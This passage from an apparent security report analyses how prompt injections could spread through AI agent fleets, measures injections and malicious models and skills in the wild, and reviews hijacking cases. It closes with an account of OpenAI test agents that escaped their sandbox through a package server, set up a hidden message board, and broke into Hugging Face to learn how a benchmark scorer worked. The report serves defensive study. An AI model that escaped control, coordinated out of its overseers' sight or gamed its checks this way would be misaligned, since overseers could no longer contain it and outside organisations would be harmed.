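The average outbreak therefore stops at five agents, even in a fleet of 2,000. With six readers, R is 1.2 and each round is larger than the last on average. The twentieth round would average about 38 agents, and growth would slow only as the attack ran out of new agents to compromise. If readers respond independently, about 63% of outbreaks that start from one agent still die out early by chance when R is 1.2. Starting with five agents instead of one raises the chance of a large outbreak from about 37% to 90%.

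In the 30-assistant networks of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each assistant that was infected early passed the infection to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This average later fell below one because few uninfected assistants remained.

The next table applies the formula to four defences, starting from the case with six readers. The effects are assumptions chosen to illustrate how each defence works.

| Defence | Assumed effect | R |
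|---|---|---|
| None | Six readers, p = 20% | 1.2 |
| Authenticated messages | None, because the hijacked sender is genuine | 1.2 |
| Restricted channels | Four readers instead of six | 0.8 |
| Separate memories, with a check before storing | The check stops half the instructions | 0.6 |
| Half the fleet on a second model that resists the same text | p = 5% between different models | 0.75 |
| Half the fleet on a weaker model | p = 50% for readers on that model | 2.1 |

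Authentication proves who sent a message, so it stops outsiders from posing as invoice agents and prevents some outbreaks from starting. But Wu and colleagues point out that a recognised sender may itself be compromised. Recording where the content came from is more useful because, with labels like those in FIDES, a note based on a stranger's email would remain untrusted however many agents copied it.

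Restricting channels is the most dependable of the four because it doesn't require a model to recognise anything. If all 2,000 invoice agents read the shared notes, k is 1,999, and spread dies out only if p is below about 0.05%. Even GPT-6 Astra might not be resistant enough, since 0.21% of GPT-Red's attempts against it succeeded in OpenAI's test. The firm could show each note only to agents whose clients use the supplier it describes, or drop the notes altogether. Having fewer readers also limits damage from false information, which *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* treats as a separate kind of spread. A false note saying that a supplier always adds a surcharge could mislead every agent that reads it without hijacking any of them.

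Giving each assistant a separate memory is not enough on its own. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had separate memories, but the attack spread through files. Checking what an assistant is about to store looks more promising. An existing classifier flagged every infected memory from the main attack, though that attack was not designed to evade it. The classifier also wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. Wiping an infected assistant's memory helps only until the assistant reads another infected file. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects that if each agent has five contacts per cycle and operators clean half of all infected agents every cycle, 37% to 58% of agents would still be infected at any time. This calculation assumes that cleaned agents can be reinfected immediately.

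A second model helps only if the attack transfers poorly to it. In the example with six readers, three on each model, R stays below one only if p between different models is below about 13%. Papadopoulos and colleagues developed their harmful-action attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 and found that the attacks usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, while Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Agents running on the same model also tend to fail together, so p for a particular text may be far above or below the average.

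### How closely the simulations resemble real deployments

Several features of the simulations made spread easier than it would usually be in practice. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, every assistant in a network ran on the same model, and the researchers developed a separate attack for each model. The attack on Luna took 4,002 test jobs to develop, and they abandoned one on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. They also designed the 30-assistant networks so that outbreaks would neither die out nor reach every assistant too easily, so an R of 1.3 to 2.1 does not predict how an attack would spread in any real fleet. However, a shared model is realistic for the invoice agents, and an attacker could divide the cost of developing one attack across all 2,000.

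Real systems may also have connections that their operators don't know about. Wu and colleagues examined public tools for testing agents and found one whose supposedly separate environments could exchange data by default. Agents in OpenAI's tests have used unauthorised message boards.

The evidence from real networks is more reassuring. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading messages, none very successful. They also tried and failed to create a spreading message on a local copy of the site. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the attack.

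A more capable attacker might do better, but neither *Mind Viruses* nor *Share-Borne AI Virus* compared strong attackers with weak ones. In both, AI models did much of the work of developing the attacks. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found self-copying prompt injections in simulated environments (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against such attacks.

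## Measurements of AI systems in use

Most of the attacks described so far took place in laboratories and contests. Since late 2025, researchers and security companies have also counted planted instructions on the open web, malicious files on public hubs, and poorly protected tool servers. They found that planted instructions are rare and mostly crude, and that malicious add-ons for agents are a more immediate danger. These counts cover only detectable attacks in public places, so they exclude most of what an invoice agent reads.

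### Planted instructions on the open web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then reviewed the matches from these 1.2 billion pages, because articles about prompt injection can contain the same phrases. More than half of the 27,860 matches were false alarms. The rest were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million searched.

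Few of these were attacks in the usual sense. Website operators had placed 81% of them on their own sites, typically to make data-collecting bots produce garbage, to forbid reuse of the content, or to reveal which visitors were AI systems. The researchers added about 3,300 cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines. Of the combined 15,387 cases, 13 were attempts to extract private data and 157 were attempts to get an agent to run a command, such as deleting a database.

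Google ran a similar search on several editions of Common Crawl, using its Gemini model to sort the matches and people to check the results. In April 2026 it reported pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a few simple attempts at data theft. It found almost none of the advanced methods that researchers had published. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers.

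Security companies have described the problem as more serious. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported on injections it found in data from the company's security systems. Of these, 14.2% aimed to destroy data and 28.6% aimed only to produce irrelevant output, but Unit 42 did not say how many pages the percentages came from. One page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve a fraudulent advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed reviewer.

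Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found in the spring of 2026 by searching for four stock phrases. One of them, which instructs AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, is also among Unit 42's examples, so the two companies' findings overlap. Sewani classified another page as an attempt to steal an access key, but its planted text also tells the AI not to reveal a "flag", the term for a hidden answer in hacking contests, so the page may be part of a puzzle. Both companies sell protection against such pages, so they have a reason to interpret unclear cases as attacks.

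The public searches relied mainly on known phrases, so they would miss routine-sounding texts like those that evaded detectors in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Khodayari and colleagues say their method can also miss injections in other languages, pages that require a login, and sites that show the planted text only to AI visitors. None of the four counts covers email, which is the invoice agents' main input.

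### Malicious models and add-ons on public hubs

Hubs are easier to study because researchers can download a file and run it in isolation to see what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) did this with 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. At the same rate, the 40,000 models from the other two hubs would have included about 16, so attackers seem to prefer the best-known hub.

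Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, tested 77,974 Hugging Face files from repositories last updated in 2025 and confirmed 23 as malicious. The table compares these results with those of an earlier project, MalHug, and with a count of agent skills. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent, and they usually run with all the user's permissions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected the skills from two community registries in January 2026.

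| Count | Sample | Confirmed malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug | More than 705,000 models | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Digregorio and colleagues | 77,974 model files | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Ali and Case | 105,000 models on Hugging Face | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 agent skills | 157 | 1 in 630 |

The rates for models do not show that the problem is growing, because each team used a different method and sample. Digregorio and colleagues, for example, tested only certain file formats and only what happened when a model loaded. The rates also count every upload equally, but a firm that downloads a popular model from a known publisher probably faces a lower risk than one that picks at random. One malicious model that Ali and Case found gave its author remote control of the computer that loaded it. It stayed undetected for three days and had 108 downloads, though nobody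 knows how many of those led to a break-in.

Ali and Case also ran four existing scanners on the 41 malicious models. The scanners caught between 29% and 93% of them, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56%. The true shares may be lower, because the comparison leaves out any malicious model that Ali and Case's own tool missed. Their tool flags a model only if the model does something harmful during the test.

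All three model counts cover code that attacks the computer, not hidden behaviour in the weights. A model trained to propose payments to a certain supplier would pass these tests, since it would do nothing unusual to the computer. The accounting firm can therefore learn from these rates how often someone tries to take over its server through a model file, but not how many models have backdoors like those in the poisoning experiments.

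The share of skills counted as malicious depends heavily on how researchers define the term. Liu and colleagues mention one earlier scan that flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky and another, by Cisco, that rated 10.7% as critical. The Liu team's own software flagged 4.4%. The team then ran the flagged skills in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait, reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously, and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original sample. The higher figures mostly measure code that could be dangerous, such as a script that reads passwords for a legitimate reason. The 0.16% figure is probably an undercount, because the team did not run the 94,093 skills that its software had not flagged.

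The number of malicious skills is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. One attacker had published 54% of those that Liu and colleagues confirmed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed cases on another marketplace, ClawHub, with copies counted separately and many flagged skills still unreviewed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 86% of which instructed the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. A few large campaigns produced most of that set, so the difference between 76 and 703 may reflect how active a few attackers were and how long the reviewers kept looking.

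Most of these skills were ordinary malware packaged as add-ons. They are more dangerous than a planted web page because a malicious script can steal passwords without having to fool a model. They are also easy for a narrow system to avoid. An invoice agent doesn't need public add-ons, so the firm can forbid them.

### Tool servers that strangers can reach

Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If an MCP server doesn't check who is calling, a stranger can use its tools directly, without hijacking an agent. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that scans in July 2026 found about 640 active MCP servers on the public internet. The researchers tested 414 of them, and 380 (92%) had some weakness in how they checked identity.

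The 92% includes servers that lack OAuth, a standard login method, but may use another one, so fewer than 92% may have been open to anyone. The sample is also small compared with the more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints that the scanning company Censys had estimated in May. It is unstable too, as 193 of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan were missing from the next, three days later. Some may have been short-lived experiments with nothing worth stealing.

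Scans like the one in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) start from public records and search engines for internet-connected machines. They miss servers on private networks, where the accounting firm would presumably keep its supplier lookup. Such a server may have weaker checks than a public one, because its owner assumes that only trusted programs can reach it.

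### The review of 100 agents

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), published in June 2026 on the website of the security company Adversa AI, rated 100 commercial and publicly available agents and put 11% of them in its best category (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, 2026). The figure has been widely repeated, including in the trade press, where Help Net Security published *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026). The security vendor Netskope used the remaining share in its headline, *89% of AI Agents Are One Bad Document Away From Being Weaponized* (2026).

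Nobody tested the agents with a hostile document, so the review doesn't support the claim that only 11% would withstand one. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, an automated series of AI models collected public documents about each agent and rated its default settings, and people reviewed flagged results and approved the final list. Each agent received scores for attack surface (A, 1 to 10), blast radius (B, 1 to 10) and defences (D, 0 to 15). Blast radius is the damage a hijacker could do with the agent.

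The 11% are the agents with A of at least 5 and D of at least 7. Another 33% have D of at least 7 but a smaller attack surface. So 44% of the agents met the review's own standard for defence, but the headlines count three quarters of those as failures. A well-defended invoice agent with three tools would probably count as a failure because it is too narrow for the best category.

The warning about a single document is based on a different result. Neelou and colleagues found that 98 of the 100 agents could read private data, take in text from outsiders, and act on the outside world or send information to it. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. An agent with all three abilities has a route for stealing data, but the test deliberately ignores any defences along that route. In experiments on agents with such a route, attack success rates have ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%.

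AIRQ also combines the three scores into one, where higher is supposed to be better:

score = B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5).

B multiplies everything else, so halving the damage an agent could do halves its score if A and D stay the same. The formula is meant to reward capability that has matching defences, but an operator that wants to give each agent as little access as possible would lower its agents' scores by cutting their access.

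### What agents may do, and which defences operators use

Public documents are better evidence of how a product is set up when it ships. Neelou and colleagues judged that 38% of the agents complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly react. An off switch would come too late to stop the first such action, such as a bad payment, but could still prevent later ones. AIRQ does not rate whether an operator can switch an agent off. The review also found that 37% of the agents keep good logs but have weak controls against harm.

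Many of the agents, including most coding and office assistants, act under their user's identity. If someone hijacks one, the log records the attacker's actions as the user's. Business process agents more often have their own accounts, which makes their actions easier to trace. Separate keys for each client would give the accounting firm the same benefit.

These ratings describe products rather than how customers run them. Neelou and colleagues say that the same platform's score can differ by several points depending on how a customer configures it, and that protective controls are often off by default or cost extra. Only 17% of the credit they gave for defences rested on public evidence such as inspectable code. Some of the other defences may work well, but buyers can't easily check. A survey of operators' settings would be more useful to the firm than another product rating.

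File formats show more directly what people do. Digregorio and colleagues say that formats that can carry code remain widespread, and they found 88,789 files in five common PyTorch and Keras formats in repositories last updated in 2025. This count is not an adoption rate, because they selected repositories that used these two frameworks and did not count files in safer formats. They also did not set out to measure how many publishers sign their models.

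PyTorch, a common framework for running models, has a restricted loading mode that refuses files containing unexpected code. When Digregorio and colleagues tested it on a set of older-format models, it blocked every malicious one but also refused 38% of the 254 harmless ones. They suspect that such failures lead users to turn protections off. The accounting firm would have less reason to do so, because it needs only one model and can choose one that loads safely.

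### How often attempts succeed

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the planted texts they had found on 13 models, which had to summarise the page containing each text. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models did so in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, which removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden. The models had no tools, and following the text could be as harmless as answering in German.

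Combining the two results gives a rough idea of the background risk. If an agent reads random web pages, the chance that a page contains a planted text and the agent follows it is

(9,676 / 1.2 billion) × 1.6% ≈ 1 in 8 million.

A fleet that read 100,000 such pages a day would follow an injected instruction about once every 80 days, or once every 16 days if its models were small and read plain text. Most of these lapses would do no damage. But the estimate assumes that nobody is targeting the fleet. If an attacker emailed injections to all 2,000 invoice agents, the rarity of injections elsewhere would not matter.

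Contests test agents against people who are deliberately targeting them. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes a contest on the platform Gray Swan Arena in which attackers successfully attacked all 50 agents, with violations in about 4% of chats. That is not far above the rate for texts from the web, but the contestants were asking for much more harmful things and could keep trying until something worked. Someone who leaves a stock phrase on a web page usually makes one attempt and never learns the result.

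Google's researchers think attackers have had little reason to put more work into injection, because it was difficult and hijacked systems often couldn't do much. They expect more and better attacks as agents gain abilities and attackers automate their work. The number of attempts people have made so far is a poor guide to how many a frontier model would make, because each attempt would take it so little effort.

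Neelou and colleagues found that most confirmed real-world compromises of agents came through the supply chain, while most chains of actions that began with an injection came from laboratories. This probably reflects both what attackers do now and what investigators can find. A malicious skill stays on a public registry until someone examines it, but an overpayment caused by a planted email looks like any other payment, and the client may never report it.

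## Case reports of AI tools hijacked by people

Criminals were behind only a few of the published cases in which people hijacked companies' AI tools. In most of the others, security researchers broke into a product to show that it was possible. The largest crime was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, in which the attackers used one of the company's own AI tools. Observers disagree about how much AI contributed to the theft.

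### The Binance theft

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the incident report that Binance published on 3 November. The attackers took five months to get into Binance's systems. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

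In September, they contacted another engineer who was looking for a new job, interviewed him for a post at a fake company and gave him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. They took 233 million XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies.

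Binance detected the theft that evening and tried to freeze withdrawals. But the attackers were still taking money nearly four hours after the first transfer, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies the accusation.

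Cryptocurrency platforms froze about $2.7 billion of the stolen money. US authorities got a court's permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of that (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). Binance announced in November that it had replaced everything the thieves took (Law360, *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*).

Binance also rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026). The company is spending more on AI-enabled detection and plans a fund for security research, according to *Binance: Hackers used fake job interview to compromise computers in attack* (The Jerusalem Post). Better detection might have shortened the theft, but Binance had detected the infection in June and the attackers still used what they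 had learned.

Constantin doesn't explain what the AI tool was allowed to do, or whether the attackers fooled its model with planted text. They may instead have used the tool from the laptop of an engineer who was entitled to use it. In that case, the model's input may have contained nothing suspicious, and training the model to resist prompt injection would not have helped.

### How much the AI mattered

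Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the internal AI tool was the only new thing about the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he adds that the attack also used a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, none of which "required a model."

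Others suspect that the attackers used AI. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use it to research and deceive their targets. The fake recruiter shared a social media account with personal photos and videos. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, suggests that AI may have produced the photos and videos, but says this is unclear. Segal could be right even if the attackers did use AI, since they could have used a model for work that doesn't require one.

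Landymore's headline blames vibe coding, the practice of letting AI write one's software. The engineer whose computer was infected in June had wanted to install an AI coding tool, but he downloaded a fake copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. Someone installing almost any developer tool could have made the same mistake.

The AI tool probably mattered less than the credentials and the deployment permission. It helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others, but they might have found another way to do that from inside the company. The theft itself depended on credentials that let their holder run a script against the signing service.

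Segal also calls this the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Smaller attacks had raised the same question a year earlier. In July 2025, someone slipped destructive instructions for an AI assistant into a release of Amazon's Q coding extension, but an error in the attacker's code kept them from running. In August 2025, tampered releases of Nx, a popular tool for building software, used AI assistants already installed on developers' computers to search for sensitive files. Both attackers had obtained credentials that let them change the software, and the publishers replaced those credentials afterwards.

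Companies may learn of such attacks late because employees have reasons to keep quiet. Segal notes that someone who catches malware in a job interview can't report it without admitting that they were looking for another job. He has no information that this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report attacks, and calls this a cheap fix.

### Demonstrations by researchers

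EchoLeak, from June 2025, is the demonstration closest to the invoice agents. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using its user's mail and documents. An email from a stranger could make Copilot leak the user's data without the user clicking anything. The attack abused Copilot's permission to read whatever its user could read. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, and said no customers had been affected.

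ForcedLeak, a July 2025 demonstration, targeted Salesforce's Agentforce, whose agents work with customer records. A stranger could make an agent send those records out by entering text in a public enquiry form. A list of approved web domains should have limited where data could go, but one domain on the list had expired and anyone could buy it for $5. The list was a form of enforcement outside the model, and it failed because nobody had kept it up to date. The accounting firm's file of registered suppliers could fail in a similar way if it still listed closed companies whose details someone else had taken over.

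In June 2026, the company Tenet Security demonstrated an attack it calls agentjacking. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how text planted in Sentry, a service that collects software error reports, could make a coding agent run an attacker's code. The code ran with all the permissions of the developer using the agent, which could expose passwords, private source code and cloud systems.

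Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and said it had confirmed the problem on more than 100 real targets. The agents ran the code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. This fits the poor record of defences that rely on added instructions. Ordinary security software didn't flag the activity, because agents normally run commands for their developers.

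Tenet also found 2,388 organisations where a stranger could add to the error reports, though some of them may have no coding agent reading those reports. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks widespread. Still, the attack would suit someone targeting a fleet of agents, since they could send the same text to thousands of projects at once. Muncaster mentions no fix by Sentry or the makers of the agents.

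In July 2026, the company Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could, without any planted text, make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The assistant's software accepted a command without checking that it came from the user. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking. A language model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have been just as exposed, because the command came through a channel that the software trusted. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) nonetheless presents the attack as one of four in July with a shared flaw.

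### The count of 21 multi-stage attacks

A review from January 2026 reports at least 21 documented attacks that went through four or more stages. It is an academic paper, *The Promptware Kill Chain*, by Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman, Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi. They divide an attack into seven stages:

1. getting planted text into the model's input
2. overcoming the model's restrictions
3. exploring what the application can reach
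4. persisting beyond a single use
5. receiving new orders from the attacker
6. spreading to other applications or users
7. causing the harm

The count varies within the paper. The abstract gives 21, the introduction gives at least 15, and the table of attacks by period adds up to 22. The introduction's figure may cover only 2025 and January 2026, for which the table lists exactly 15.

Brodt and colleagues drew the attacks from 36 studies and incidents between February 2023 and January 2026. They call these prominent but don't explain how they searched for them or decided which to include. Almost all of the 36 are researchers' demonstrations. The exception, according to the review, is a November 2024 incident in which someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The review calls this the first real financial impact of such an attack, but Freysa was a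 public game in which people paid for the chance to win that money by outwitting the agent.

The table shows how the number of stages changed over time.

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Spread to other applications or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 8 |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have become steadily more elaborate, which is plausible because the products gained memory, tools and access to more data over the same period. But the share of attacks with four or more stages rose only from 58% to 71% between the last two periods, and with so few cases that could easily be chance. Researchers also have little reason to publish a simple attack once everyone knows that simple attacks work.

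An attack can reach four stages without being much of a campaign. The review counts EchoLeak as a four-stage attack partly because the planted email stays in the mailbox, where the assistant may retrieve it again, and it treats this as persistence. By the same standard, an attacker would have persistence against an invoice agent once a fraudulent email was in a client's mailbox, even if the agent had not yet done anything wrong.

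Attackers kept control of a hijacked model less often, and they kept sending it new orders through its prompts in only two of the 36 cases. In several others, the attacker used planted text to start a program on the computer and then controlled the computer with ordinary malware. An attacker who can do that no longer needs the AI tool. This is one reason that coding assistants, which can run programs and often have access to passwords, account for 7 of the 21 most recent cases. The invoice agents can't run programs, so a hijacker would have to keep working through the model and its three tools.

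### What failed in each case

The table below gives the main failure in each case and a defence that would probably have stopped it. The defences are inferred from how the attacks worked, and nobody has tested them by repeating the attacks.

| Case | Main failure | Defence that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Binance | Stolen credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad | Separate approval for any change that can move money from the wallets |
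| Amazon Q and Nx | Misused publishing credentials | Narrow, short-lived credentials for publishing |
| EchoLeak | The model's judgement, combined with broad access to data | A fixed rule on where private data may go |
| ForcedLeak | The model's judgement, combined with an outdated rule | Regular checks of the approved domains |
| Agentjacking | The model's judgement, combined with a developer's full permissions | Running the agent on an isolated machine without valuable credentials |
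| Claude for Chrome | A flaw in ordinary software | Checking that the user gave the command |

In the three cases where the model's judgement failed, the model also had more access than its task required, or a rule meant to contain it was out of date. A more robust model would have made these attacks harder. But Tenet's planted text looked the same as Sentry's own guidance, so even a careful model would have had little basis for telling them apart. Limiting the agent's access would have helped however convincing the text was.

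The crimes depended mostly on credentials and tampered software, while most of the demonstrations depended on planted text. Neelou and colleagues saw the same split in their review of commercial agents. Criminals may prefer methods they already know how to profit from, while researchers get more attention for new ones. The accounting firm would therefore be making a mistake if it spent its whole security budget on preventing prompt injection and left one employee able to change the software that all 2,000 agents use.

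The firm's rule on registered bank accounts wouldn't cover all of these cases either. It stops payments to strangers, but an attack like EchoLeak steals information without making a payment. The firm would need another rule to keep the contents of a client's mailbox from leaving the system. That rule should be fairly easy to enforce for an agent that never has to write to outsiders, and much harder for a general office assistant that sends mail all day.

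Human review would have been a weak substitute for such rules. Brodt and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Trail of Bits got GitHub Copilot to insert a backdoor into a software project, and the change passed human code review. At Binance, requiring a person to approve each change to the signing service might have stopped the theft, but only if the attackers hadn't also taken over that person's computer. Segal's simpler advice for the earlier stage is to run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards, because this works whether or not anyone notices something wrong.

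### Human attackers and frontier models

These cases are only indirect evidence about a misaligned frontier model because people chose the targets and goals, as they did in the experiments. But the cases do show that products companies use have these weaknesses. A frontier model with at least the attackers' skills and access could exploit them too, and GPT-Red already writes better prompt injections than the human testers OpenAI compared it with.

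Human attackers also have limited time. Fooling one engineer at Binance took a fake company and several rounds of interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. That much effort makes sense for attackers who hope to steal billions, but not to get access to one small company's invoices. A frontier model could run many such approaches at once for the cost of the computing, so firms that criminals have never found worth attacking may be less safe than their history suggests.

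A model might also have different goals from a human thief. Investigators could follow the Binance thieves because they had to move and exchange the stolen currency to profit from it. A model seeking computing time, or long-term access to many systems, could avoid conspicuous transfers and might leave much less for investigators to find. Published cases come mainly from attackers who got caught and researchers who wanted credit, so they probably underrepresent attacks that leave little evidence, whether by people or models.

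The distinction between human and AI attackers is also becoming less clear. If the experts Constantin cites are right, North Korean hackers already use models to choose and deceive their targets, so cases like Binance may show what people can do with AI's help. That would make them somewhat better evidence about AI attackers than purely human crimes are. However, none of the published accounts separates the model's contribution from the people's, so we can't use them to estimate how much more a better model would have achieved.

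## Case reports of frontier models that broke into outside systems

In July and August 2026, three AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that frontier models had attacked real organisations during security tests without being told to. The models mostly targeted servers, passwords and access keys, but one agent in AISI's test also tried to plant instructions for other AI systems.

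### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case began in OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI tests new models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and cuts many of these sandboxes off from the internet. The models still need to install software, so the sandboxes could connect to an internal server running Artifactory, a package manager made by JFrog. That server could access the internet to fetch packages.

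The models learned to use the server to leave messages for one another and to access the internet. The table gives the main dates, mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with a spreadsheet task tries to break through the package server to reach online files, and fails |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the server asking others for a missing file, and a message board develops |
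| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovers the takeover, rebuilds the server and restarts its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
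| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own servers leads its staff to the connection with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role |

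The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained some private data and credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's messaging platform. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and says the company checked its published software and found it clean.

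Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. These figures are approximate because the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

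The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had worked out how to produce the secret answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

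Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. Both ran without the hacking filters, standing instructions and reviewing models that OpenAI uses in its products. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's production software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This result is reassuring about OpenAI's products, but not about unreleased models or open-weight models run without such protections.

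### Credentials, warnings and controls

Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package server. Agents used it to build the first message board, without exploiting any flaw, and later as a first step towards administrator control. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) describes a similar weakness at Hugging Face, where one shared credential gave the highest level of access to groups of servers. The accounting firm's master key to the payment system would be the same kind of mistake.

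The agents found the 14 Hugging Face tokens in public view and another service's login details in a public archive of pasted text. The firm can search for its own exposed tokens and make them expire quickly, and software can do both for 2,000 agents about as easily as for one. These precautions matter more against AI attackers, because hundreds of them can search for forgotten tokens at once and share what they find.

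Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances to detect the activity early. When a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the significance of the message board that another team had seen in May. They fixed the flaw they had found, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests restarting.

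These alerts were easy to dismiss because the models were being tested on hacking. Strange behaviour should be easier to recognise in narrow agents, since an invoice agent, for example, has no reason to scan a network. But if different employees each handle a few alerts, nobody may notice that 50 agents are doing the same strange thing. Someone needs to see all the alerts and have the authority to stop all the agents.

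The controls also had a common weak point. On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the machine hosting its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network rules blocked it. The agent then went through the package server. The first requirement for a checkpoint outside the model is that it covers every route, and these fixed rules didn't, although they worked as designed.

To see why a common weak point matters, suppose that an attacker has to get past three controls and has a 5% chance against each. If the controls are independent, the chance of getting past all three is

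0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%,

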